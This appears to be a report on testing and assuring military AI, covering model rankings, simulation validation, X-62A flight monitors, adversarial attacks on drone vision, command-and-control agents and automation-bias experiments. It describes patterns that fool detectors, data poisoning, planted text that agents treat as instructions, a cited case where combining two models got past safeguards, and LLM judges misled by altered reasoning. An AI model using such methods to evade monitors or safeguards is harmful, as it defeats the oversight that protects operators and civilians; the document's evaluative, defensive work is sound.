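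Not every field trial with soldiers is an operational test, which normally sets the software version, the tasks and the measures of success beforehand and then gives the system to a typical unit. For example, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that in June 2026 Australian, British and American soldiers programmed drone swarms that picked out targets among woodland on Salisbury Plain. They were exploring tactics with what one of them called "pretty simple AI software".

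The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) recommends repeated testing that combines live, virtual and constructive methods. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment; in a constructive test, the people are simulated too. The guidebook warns that AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". When something unexpected happens in a live trial, testers should therefore reproduce it in the simulator and run many variations before flying again.

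### The AI Model Arena

The UK Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena mostly covers the cheap end of this range. In November 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* presented it as a pilot that could assess up to 100 suppliers' models at once. *AI in defence*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, dates its opening to March 2026. The British company Advai runs the tests. According to Fawcett's article for Advai, *The AI Model Arena* (2025), suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface, and all models undergo the same tests.

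The Arena scores models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. For the truck tool, performance might be the share of trucks it finds. Fawcett defines reliability, robustness and security as consistent behaviour under normal, unusual and adversarial conditions respectively. Reliability tests might use ordinary daylight footage, robustness tests might add rain or half-hidden trucks, and security tests might include a pattern designed to fool the model.

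A ranking shows which models did best on a set of tests, which gives buyers better evidence than sales presentations. But luck can inflate the top score. Suppose 100 models would each find 80 percent of trucks in the long run, and each is tested on 500 trucks. If their errors are independent, the top score will typically be 84 or 85 percent. Retesting the leaders on new footage would correct for this.

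The ranking of two models can depend on the mix of test cases. Suppose model A finds 95 percent of trucks in the open and 40 percent of those under nets, while model B finds 85 and 75 percent. If four-fifths of the test trucks are in the open, A finds 84 percent overall and B finds 83. If the enemy puts half its trucks under nets, A finds only 67.5 percent and B finds 80. If artillery needs 95 percent of the trucks found, neither model is good enough in either case.

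The ministry describes the Arena as a way of "triaging" suppliers before the fuller testing that precedes deployment. In the same announcement, it predicts that the approach will eventually provide the same insight as more intensive reviews. This might be true for questions about the model alone, but it is hard to see how it could be true for the truck tool as a whole, since the Arena's tests don't include the analysts, the field laptop or the drone's radio link.

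A 2026 competition shows the filter at work. The tender notice, UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, asks for software to detect military objects from autonomous drones in a swarm over land. Its indicative timetable has three stages:

- **16 September to 11 October:** suppliers' models compete on a first dataset.
- **14 to 30 October:** the remaining suppliers work with military users and "increasingly representative data", and evaluation follows.
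- **Early 2027:** the selected suppliers develop their models rapidly and demonstrate that they are suitable for continued joint work.

Even the winners therefore qualify only for further development, not for operation. The notice also implies that the first-stage data are less representative than the later data, so the ministry could eliminate a model that would have done well on more representative data. Feedback from live exercises should help the remaining models, provided that the evaluators set aside some exercise footage for the final comparison.

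CSIS wants the ministry to make the Arena permanent and to define how its results should be used in assurance after deployment. At present, the people who monitor a model in service might never learn of a weakness that the Arena found in it.

### Project Zeus

Project Zeus tried to combine simulation with live testing. In October 2023, ten small and medium-sized companies gave a three-day demonstration at Radnor Range in Wales. According to Dstl's *Project Zeus*, they connected existing equipment models to the ministry's simulation software and built a layered synthetic copy of a live range. The scenarios accounted for satellite navigation, weather and terrain. Testers would generate evidence in the copy and validate it through live trials.

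Dstl reports that the companies connected the models rapidly, but it gives no figures for how closely simulated and live results agreed. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that engineers can build such a test bed, but not yet that its results can be trusted.

To provide that evidence, testers could check a simulator like this:

1. They choose what to compare, such as the distance at which a drone first detects a truck, and how large a difference they will accept.
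2. They fly the drone on the real range and record its path, the light, the wind and the quality of the satellite signal.
3. They recreate each flight in the simulator and run the same version of the software.
4. They compare the results flight by flight and use some of the flights to correct the simulator.
5. They check the corrected simulator against flights that they kept back.
6. They record the conditions in which it passed, and treat simulated results from outside those conditions as unproven.

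The testers should check the simulator against flights that were not used to correct it, just as they should test the tool on footage that was not used to train it. They should also compare simulated and live results separately for fields and woods, because a simulator that predicts too many detections in one and too few in the other can still match the live average.

Even a very large number of simulated runs cannot make up for too few live tests. Suppose a drone leaves its permitted area once in 10,000 simulated flights and never in 30 live ones. By the trial-count formula, the live flights rule out only rates above about 10 percent. The much lower simulated rate holds only if the simulator correctly models whatever makes drones stray.

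British ranges are poorly set up to supply live data for comparison with simulations. In its testing reform paper, *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, known as FATE (Future Advantage Through Evaluation), the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that ranges are often digitally isolated and lack the equipment to capture and easily share data for validating models. The ministry plans to connect them better. It has also commissioned a test bed for drone swarms that combines detailed simulation with live flights (Macey, 2026, *Applied Intuition UK to Lead Dstl Consortium for Advanced Drone Swarm Development*).

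### The X-62A flights

The best-known live trials of military AI used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The trials were part of Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme that began with simulated dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that AI agents won all five simulated fights against human pilots, but that their developers had not yet trained them to respect safety rules, including limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

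AI first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI, one of the contractors, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so engineers built a rule of thumb from the pilots into its training. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

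In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a human-piloted F-16. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in the whole campaign and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

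Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the aircraft, switch between AI agents and take over if necessary. An automatic runtime monitor, which engineers had proved in the late 1990s, backed them up. The monitor checks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said this kept every test no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

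Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but Kohler gives no count of automatic safety trips, which would better measure how often the AI approached a limit. The software also changed so much over the 21 flights that they did not all test the same product. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13 percent per flight.

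Officials declined to say how often the AI beat the human pilot. Hefron said the flights were meant to show that "we can safely test these AI agents" in air combat conditions. They are good evidence for that claim, and much of the safety came from the safety pilots and the old monitor. In combat, an enemy would not keep 2,000 feet away, and an uncrewed fighter would have no safety pilot.

The X-62 tests are also weak evidence about combat because the AI did not have to find its own opponent, according to two differing accounts. Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes that the agent received the opponent's data directly instead of working them out from sensors. The aircraft had not faced a contested environment or an uncooperative adversary. A base spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that human operators had locked onto the targets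 while the AI flew.

In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A's AI itself locked onto a crewed T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Calculating a success rate would also require the number attempted. The AI can evidently work from a real sensor, but these results don't establish whether it can handle jamming or decoys.

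Another project, Have Remy, combined a real aircraft with simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, the team trained AI agents in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best to more detailed ones. It then chose at least five for about six live flights in autumn 2025. The agents mostly flew as expected, but one surprised its crew when it turned left by rolling right and pushing the nose down, which made them float out of their seats.

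The participants judged the project by whether the agents' skills carried over from simulation to flight, and concluded that they did. Their test could show that the real jet responds to the controls much as the simulated one does, but it could not check the missile model. If an agent had learned to exploit an error in that model, the jet might fly the manoeuvre perfectly and still be hit by a real missile.

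### Trying to make the system fail

An enemy will work hard to deceive the truck tool, so testers should try first. In adversarial testing, a team looks for ways to make a system fail. Against the truck tool, it could use:

- **Camouflage:** nets, paint or printed patterns that make the tool miss a real truck.
- **Decoys:** inflatable trucks that draw false flags and waste the analysts' time.
- **Altered inputs:** small changes to the video after it leaves the camera, or a false position for the drone.
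- **Corrupted data:** a deliberate data-poisoning attack on a copy of the training set, to see whether the supplier's checks catch it.

*Breaking AI to Make it Better*, published in April 2025 by the British government's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), describes printed patterns that Advai developed with Dstl. David Sully, Advai's chief executive, says the patterns can make an AI-based drone mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle. The company can design them with knowledge of the model's inner workings (a "white-box" attack) or without it ("black-box"). It can also make them look like existing patterns so they are less conspicuous.

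DASA gives no success rate, viewing distance or number of models attacked, and most of the description comes from the company that makes the patterns. Its account is evidence that such attacks are possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would defeat the brigade's tool. In a 2023 trial called TORVICE, scientists attacked British and American robotic vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation to test their resilience. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported the trial without figures, so the same limitation applies.

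A useful test of the printed pattern would include trucks under ordinary sheets as a control. Suppose the tool finds 92 of 100 uncovered trucks, 70 of 100 under ordinary sheets and 30 of 100 under patterned sheets. Covering the trucks would then account for 22 of the extra misses, and the pattern for another 40. Without the control, the testers would attribute all 62 extra misses to the pattern. They should also report the distance and angle of view, because a pattern that works from 50 metres may be a blur from 500.

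Adversarial tests cannot replace random ones, because a team that hunts for failures learns little about how common they are. A failed attack shows only that a particular team, given the time and access it had, did not find a weakness. The assurance case should record who the team was and how much time and access it had, since an attack by three engineers with a week and no access to the model is a much weaker test than one by a state intelligence service.

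### Whether trial conditions stand for the field

All these tests require an inference from how the tool performed in the trial to how it will perform in use. The tester can begin by listing the differences between the two settings, such as season or the analysts' workload, and treating each as a defeater to answer. If the tool does equally well at six camera angles, it will probably do as well at a seventh between them, but an angle well outside their range would need its own trial.

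A stronger approach is to test the reasoning used to extend results from one site to another. Before moving from desert to forest, the testers could use their desert results and simulator to predict what share of the trucks the tool will find there. If they predict 85 percent and measure 60, they have learned that their reasoning does not work. Several correct predictions at deliberately different sites would justify more confidence in their prediction for the next site than thousands of further runs in the desert.

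In FATE, the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that it is neither practical nor affordable to test increasingly capable, integrated and adaptive systems realistically within the UK. Trials can be observed by satellite, ranges cannot easily reproduce the radio interference of a modern battlefield, and neither live tests nor isolated virtual ones can usefully represent advanced enemy systems. The ministry therefore aims to combine simulation and range trials with data from training, exercises and operations.

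This seems the right direction, but testers will rely on simulation most for conditions they cannot reproduce live, such as a new enemy jammer, and they cannot check the simulator in those conditions. If nobody knows how the jammer behaves, adding more kinds of test won't supply that information.

Data from a current war can supply some of the evidence. In September 2026, Ukraine gave British companies access to battlefield data for developing AI drones (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Footage of vehicles that crews were trying to hide is likely to be a better test than footage of trucks parked on a British range. But it comes from particular drones and fronts, and the enemy keeps changing its methods. Testers should record when and where each clip was filmed, and set an expiry date for any claim that depends on it.

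## How far test evidence carries over to AI agents in command and control

An AI agent is a model with added software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. Like evidence about the truck tool, evidence about an agent goes out of date when the enemy or the supplier changes something, but it can also go out of date just because the agent has been running.

Suppose a brigade commander asks an agent where an enemy supply convoy will stop tonight. The agent's language model draws up a plan and calls on tools, such as a road map, the truck tool's flags and the system that assigns drones. It reads each result before choosing the next step. It may have a second agent do part of the work, such as estimating the convoy's fuel. It also keeps a memory, so it can use tonight's work in tomorrow's answer. The truck tool is finished once it has drawn a box, but the agent might take 50 steps that nobody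 specified in advance.

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to carry out a mission. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as the situation develops. An agent that sends a drone to check a second road is already exercising some control.

### Agent Network

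In June 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched a set of AI agents for command and control called Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

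The announcement names two companies, Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Lumbra is a start-up founded in 2025.

The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but the announcement contains no test plan, measures or pass marks. Testers need to examine the options an agent leaves out as well as those it presents to the commander. If an agent finds 12 possible targets and presents three, it has already made most of the selection by excluding the other nine.

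Outsiders disagree about what agents can do. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, the former software executive Vishal Sikka argues that language models cannot reliably handle tasks that need more computation than they can perform. This does limit a single short answer, but an agent can take more steps or pass a calculation to another program. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and worries more about confident agents that nobody is watching. A defence intelligence official outside the project told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

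*Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Lumbra's platform, which traces each claim an agent makes to its source data, measures agents' performance before deployment and monitors them afterwards. This is the company's own account, and it includes no test results. Tracing would help an analyst check that a report mentions a convoy, but it would not show that the report is true or that the agent looked in the right places.

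### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

To find out whether existing methods could support promises like the department's, Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 test and evaluation practices. A practice counted if its description made clear what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. The practices cover eight dimensions:

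- how well the system does its job;
- speed, cost and compatibility with other systems;
- robustness to changed or hostile conditions;
- consistency between runs and over time;
- differences in performance between groups or situations;
- security;
- safety;
- how well people and the system work together.

They also cover three stages of a system's life: tests of components, tests of the integrated system, and monitoring after deployment.

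The team then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the methods rely on, and sorted them into four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

Three assumptions concern specifiability, meaning whether testers can describe the system well enough in advance to design tests. The first is that they can divide its behaviour into classes and test a sample from each. Suppose an agent proposes two moves: a maintenance unit between two rear areas, and the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", but testers learn nothing about the danger of the second from a successful test of the first.

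Testers also assume they know what inputs the system will receive, but an agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a task group chooses which ships and aircraft to query. If testers simulate bad weather and the agent consults different radars, they can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of radar changed the result. An enemy can exploit this freedom by planting text that the agent retrieves and treats as an instruction.

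The third assumption is that the system's connections to databases, tools and other systems stay within known bounds. When an ally joins a coalition and links its own agent to the network, the list of tested connections and the record of which nation is responsible for what both go out of date.

Testers also assume that the system is stable. They treat repeated trials as draws from one unchanging process, but two headquarters can give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans without either making a mistake. Testers also treat evidence as current until someone declares a change to the system. But an agent that passes the sea picture from one watch to the next also passes on its own guesses, which affect what it does later. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

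The remaining stability assumption is that the objective stays fixed. Suppose an agent orders supplies moved from the northern front to the southern one. It may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander, and the order would look the same in both cases.

Composability is the assumption that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. One agent might write a workable supply plan, another a sound strike plan and a third a good reconnaissance plan, but each might assume a different start time. The conflict shows only when the plans are combined. Combinations can also be less secure than their parts. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models each complied with malicious requests less than 3 percent of the time, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43 percent of the time.

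Supervisability is the assumption that a person can understand the system and has the authority and time to stop it. An agent that reassigns units continuously will produce the most proposals when the fighting is heaviest and the officer has the least time to review each one. A 99 percent approval rate could then mean either that the agent's proposals are excellent or that the officer has stopped reading them before approving them.

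### Sound evidence, clear claim, failed argument

The review's main finding is that agents weaken the argument linking the evidence to the claim, and may leave both intact. Suppose the convoy agent gives the right stopping place in 285 of 300 realistic test missions, and the brigade claims that it will be right at least 90 percent of the time next month. The count is accurate, the claim is clear, and the sample is large enough. But by next month the agent will have a month of memories, access to a new database and a second agent to delegate to. The 300 missions tested the agent before these changes, and a reviewer who checks only the test report will find no error in it.

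What an agent remembers can change its behaviour after testing. This is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens the support the test evidence gives without showing that the agent has become worse. The agent might even have improved. The truck tool has a similar problem whenever its supplier updates it, but the brigade can refuse the update. Preventing the agent from remembering anything would keep the evidence current, but it would also remove an ability that the commander wanted.

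The case for this finding is mostly theoretical. Richard and colleagues compared descriptions of test methods with descriptions of agents, and ran no trials. Most of the literature they used predates the deployment of agents. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they chose through personal relationships. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and published documents tend to leave out the informal skill of people who run test ranges. The dataset of 240 practices is available only on request, so readers of the paper alone can't check how the team classified each one. The review is therefore good evidence of gaps in published methods, but weaker evidence of how often those gaps would mislead testers.

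### Errors over many steps

A small error rate at each step can become a large one over a mission. If an agent takes 50 independent steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

Real steps are not independent. If the agent puts the convoy on the wrong road at step 3, it will probably send the drone to the wrong place at step 10. Steps can also fail for a shared reason. If an outdated map spoiled every step in one mission out of 100 and no steps failed in the others, each step would succeed 99 percent of the time, and so would 99 percent of missions. If instead no two steps ever failed in the same mission, only half of the 50-step missions would be free of errors. A 99 percent success rate on each of 50 steps therefore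 shows only that between 50 and 99 percent of missions will be free of errors.

Agents can also correct their own errors. If the steps are independent and the agent immediately repairs nine out of ten errors, the share of missions with no lasting error rises from 60 to about 95 percent.

Some steps also matter more than others. A misspelled village name in the agent's notes may do no harm, while two swapped digits in a grid reference could send artillery fire onto the village. Testers should find the steps whose failure would be serious or irreversible and test those hardest. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, accordingly treats robustness over long sequences of decisions as a design requirement.

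Some measurements exist for civilian tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, five times each. Average success can hide the difference between two kinds of agent:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
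|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20 | Succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of succeeding five times out of five on a randomly chosen task | 80% | 33% |
| Consistency score | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An army could avoid giving agent A the 20 tasks it fails, but it couldn't do the same with agent B, which could fail on any task.

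Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in research. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still made many of them perform worse. However, the newest models broke far fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately.

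The review has no measurements to support its doubts about repeated trials, and these results provide some. But the researchers left out deliberate attacks, used one software set-up for each group of tasks, and tested nothing military. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores may not describe the agents a headquarters would use now.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues think testers of agents could still support ten narrower claims, covering specifiability, stability and composability, if the methods mature.

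| Claim | Proposed method | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded mission:** people can rely on the agent in a stated role and conditions | Define the conditions and sample test scenarios from them | Developers of driverless cars use it, but an enemy makes war harder to define than roads |
| **Correct path:** testers can spot a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Score each step; check logs against rules; use language models as judges | Promising research, with unreliable judges |
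| **Enforceable limits:** software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Put a rule checker between the model and its tools | Tools exist, but researchers have tried them in few conditions |
| **Discrimination:** testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeat runs from the same starting point, then monitor behaviour in use | Repetition is feasible now; monitors are early research |
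| **Diagnosis:** testers can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Keep logs, replay runs, alter one memory at a time | Works in experiments, but fielded systems rarely record where memories came from |
| **Correction:** an authorised correction reaches everything that depends on the error in time | Track which conclusions rest on which stored facts | Early research; harm can occur before every copy changes |
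| **Composition:** tests of the whole team re-establish confidence in its parts | Vary the team's structure; attack the whole team | Immature, with no common public procedure |
| **Interfaces:** testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Distort messages and watch the effects; use structured handovers | Emerging |
| **Tracing and spread:** testers can find where a failure began and how it spread | Insert known faults where agents hand over work | An old engineering method that is new to agents |
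| **Emergence:** testers can detect new behaviour in the group | Monitor many signs of change across the team | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The claim about enforceable limits is probably the most useful in the short term, because such limits resemble the runtime monitors that already protect aircraft. A rule checker could stop the convoy agent from sending a drone outside the brigade's airspace without an officer's approval, but it could not enforce "don't weaken the main attack", because nobody can reduce that instruction to a simple test.

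Judging an agent's whole run is harder. People can't read every step of thousands of runs, so researchers use another language model as the judge. In the first benchmark with expert-labelled agent runs, no such judge did well on every type of task. In a separate experiment, changing only an agent's written reasoning, and not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using these judges to explore results and decide what people should review, but not to certify a system.

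Testers could start now on distinguishing real changes in an agent's behavior from chance variation. Suppose they give the convoy agent the same problem 100 times, from the same starting memory, and it recommends the northern route 30 times. After two weeks in use, they repeat the test with its current memory, and it recommends that route 50 times. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. With only ten runs each time, a rise from three to five could easily be chance. To find the cause of the change, they could remove one memory, such as a report of a destroyed bridge, and repeat the runs. If the recommendations return to their old pattern, the report caused the change, and someone can check whether the bridge is really down.

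Teams of agents need even more runs. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Many of the proposed methods exist only in preprints and have not been validated in command and control. An assurance case could use them today for low-risk work, such as suggesting which reports an analyst should read first. In a case for targeting, they would be weak evidence, even if the research is promising.

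### Evidence with an expiry date

Some evidence about an agent can come only from using it. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding as a decision that officials must keep renewing, and want them to set conditions under which evidence expires. An entry in the convoy agent's assurance case, with invented details, might read as follows.

- **Evidence:** 285 correct answers in 300 missions over the training area, starting with an empty memory.
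- **Expires:** after 30 days, when anyone connects a new data source or agent, or when weekly checks show a change larger than the agreed limit.
- **On expiry:** the agent may summarise reports but may not assign drones.
- **To renew:** 100 fresh missions with the agent's current memory.
- **Owner of the remaining uncertainty:** the brigade's chief of staff, by name.

For the weekly check, the brigade could keep a frozen copy of the agent as first tested and give it and the current version the same sample of real tasks. A difference between their answers would not show which was right, but staff would know which tasks to examine. Comparing each week only with the week before would be a mistake because it could miss a gradual decline. If accuracy fell by one percentage point a week and the alarm were set to go off at a fall of five, the agent could lose 20 points in 20 weeks without triggering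 it.

Not every change needs a complete retest. The review borrows two ideas from other regulated fields. One is a set of rules for deciding which evidence is still valid after an update. The other is a plan in which a regulator approves a limited range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. But adding a member to a team of agents or changing its structure should mean reassessing the assurance of the whole team, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

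The main unsolved problem is where to set the limits. Nobody knows whether the evidence about the convoy agent would stay valid for 30 days or only three, or how much change should trigger a retest. A fixed expiry date is still better than none because it forces someone to review the evidence, but officials should not assume the agent is safe just because that date hasn't passed.

The US Army's cyber command fields AI agents in stages, giving them more freedom as evidence accumulates. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process in October 2026, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A task force trains agents for narrow cybersecurity roles and has them practise in an isolated network. People check the agents' work and retrain them, then let them onto the Army's live network and gradually loosen the restrictions.

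Eubank said none of the agents "have strayed to this point". The article does not give the number of agents, actions or hours, so this record cannot be used to estimate how often they would stray. The record also covers only the agents as they were trained and restricted at the time, and both retraining and looser restrictions change those conditions. A month without incident under tight restrictions is a reason to begin the next stage cautiously, but it is not evidence that the agents will behave well in it.

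Naming an owner for the uncertainty about an agent matters because the supplier, the testers and the unit can easily each leave it to the others. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposed framework for governing military agents, divides responsibility among five institutional actors. It links six ways of losing control to particular abilities of agents, and sets out measures to prevent, detect and correct each one. The owner also needs the power to act on the uncertainty, so a chief of staff in this role would need to be able to suspend the convoy agent during an operation.

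### What testing leaves to the commander

The ten claims do not cover supervisability. Richard and colleagues identify the problem but leave its assessment to future research, because assessing it requires studies of people that their 240 practices do not include. They also point out that judging whether an officer relies on an agent to the right degree requires first measuring how the agent performs. The omission is large for a system such as Agent Network, whose main stated safeguard is that commanders make every decision.

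Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks better testing would not be enough for some uses. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), she argues that, now and for the foreseeable future, armed forces cannot justifiably use agents based on language models to combine battlefield data or manage a battle where lives are at stake. Such agents decide what to look for, how to interpret it and when to consult a person. Those choices often explain why a force struck one target and not another. If human intentions no longer feature meaningfully in that explanation, she argues, human judgement is not serving its purpose, even if a person gives the final approval.

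She considers the objection that people exercise judgement beforehand, when they develop and test the agent. She replies that if an agent sets its own sub-goals and draws on changing memories, the testers' judgement is too far removed from the eventual strike. She also doubts that people could supervise such agents in real time without another AI system, which would have to do some interpreting of its own.

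Davidovic's argument is strongest against an agent with many sources and wide freedom. It seems weaker against one that may query only three named databases, must show every report it rejected and cannot assign a drone without approval, because human choices would then explain much more of the result. She accepts that some uses of agents may be compatible with human control, and that it is unclear how much armed forces use the kind she opposes. Testers could partly check her doubt about real-time supervision by planting errors in an agent's recommendations and counting how many the commander's staff catch in the time they would have in battle.

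## Evidence from experiments with human operators

Tate's definition of trustworthiness requires people to use a system correctly, so an assurance case needs to show how often operators accept the system's mistakes and how often they reject its correct answers. Both rates are needed because staff who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error but also discard all the good advice. Testers can measure these rates only by studying the people and the machine together.

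Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In experiments, it usually shows up as accepting wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, seen when people reject correct advice. An analyst with automation bias might report a bus as a truck because the truck-detection tool has put a box round it (an error of commission), or overlook a truck because it has no box (an error of omission).

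To measure both faults, researchers usually record a person's own answer, show the machine's advice and let the person change the answer. Testers should report results for wrong and right flags separately, because shares of all flags change with the tool's accuracy even if the analyst's habits stay the same. Suppose the truck tool raises 200 flags, 180 of them right, and an analyst accepts ten of the 20 wrong flags and rejects 18 of the right ones. The analyst has accepted half of the wrong flags and rejected only a tenth of the right ones. As shares of all 200 flags, however, automation bias is 5 percent and aversion 9 percent, which makes aversion look like the bigger problem.

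### An aircraft-recognition task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described the analyst or algorithm as either extensively tested or still in testing. The control rounds included no suggestion.

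People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the algorithm's suggestions. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it too much.

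The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Another result from the study is more direct evidence of how well people relied on the AI. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introduced one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

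Most of the participants were not operators, and they did barely better than guessing. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, but a trained analyst who can recognise a truck has less, so the rates in this survey would be a poor estimate for the brigade.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the survey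 group 18.2 percent. The paper's main figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44 percent of the cadets' trials and 45 percent of the public's, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce aversion. The aversion figures are probably much too high. The researchers say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis contains 516 trials, which is nearly every trial in which cadets would have received AI advice of any kind (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, gives about 524). It therefore seems to include cadets who answered correctly, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer, which the scoring would count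 as rejecting correct advice. The researchers acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot separate distrust of an algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

The result on wrong advice is more convincing, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets also scored 77 percent in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Adjusting for practice scores and AI background did not remove the gap, and neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice. Training, the academy's selection of students and the later survey date all remain possible explanations, and the researchers say they cannot prove it was training.

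Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing, while the young people in the comparison group made almost no distinction. An assurance case is supposed to let officers rely more on better-tested systems. In this experiment, though, the suggestions were right or wrong at random, so the description of testing was no guide to their accuracy.

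### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments with serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. It calls the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built AI planning tools, and the Air Force compared planning with and without them. After the first experiment, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The other two produced more detailed figures:

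| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for given targets | Draft whole courses of action, such as an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base |
| People without AI | Three options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of options workable |
| AI tools | Ten options in about eight seconds | Under one minute; 97% of the best tool's options workable |

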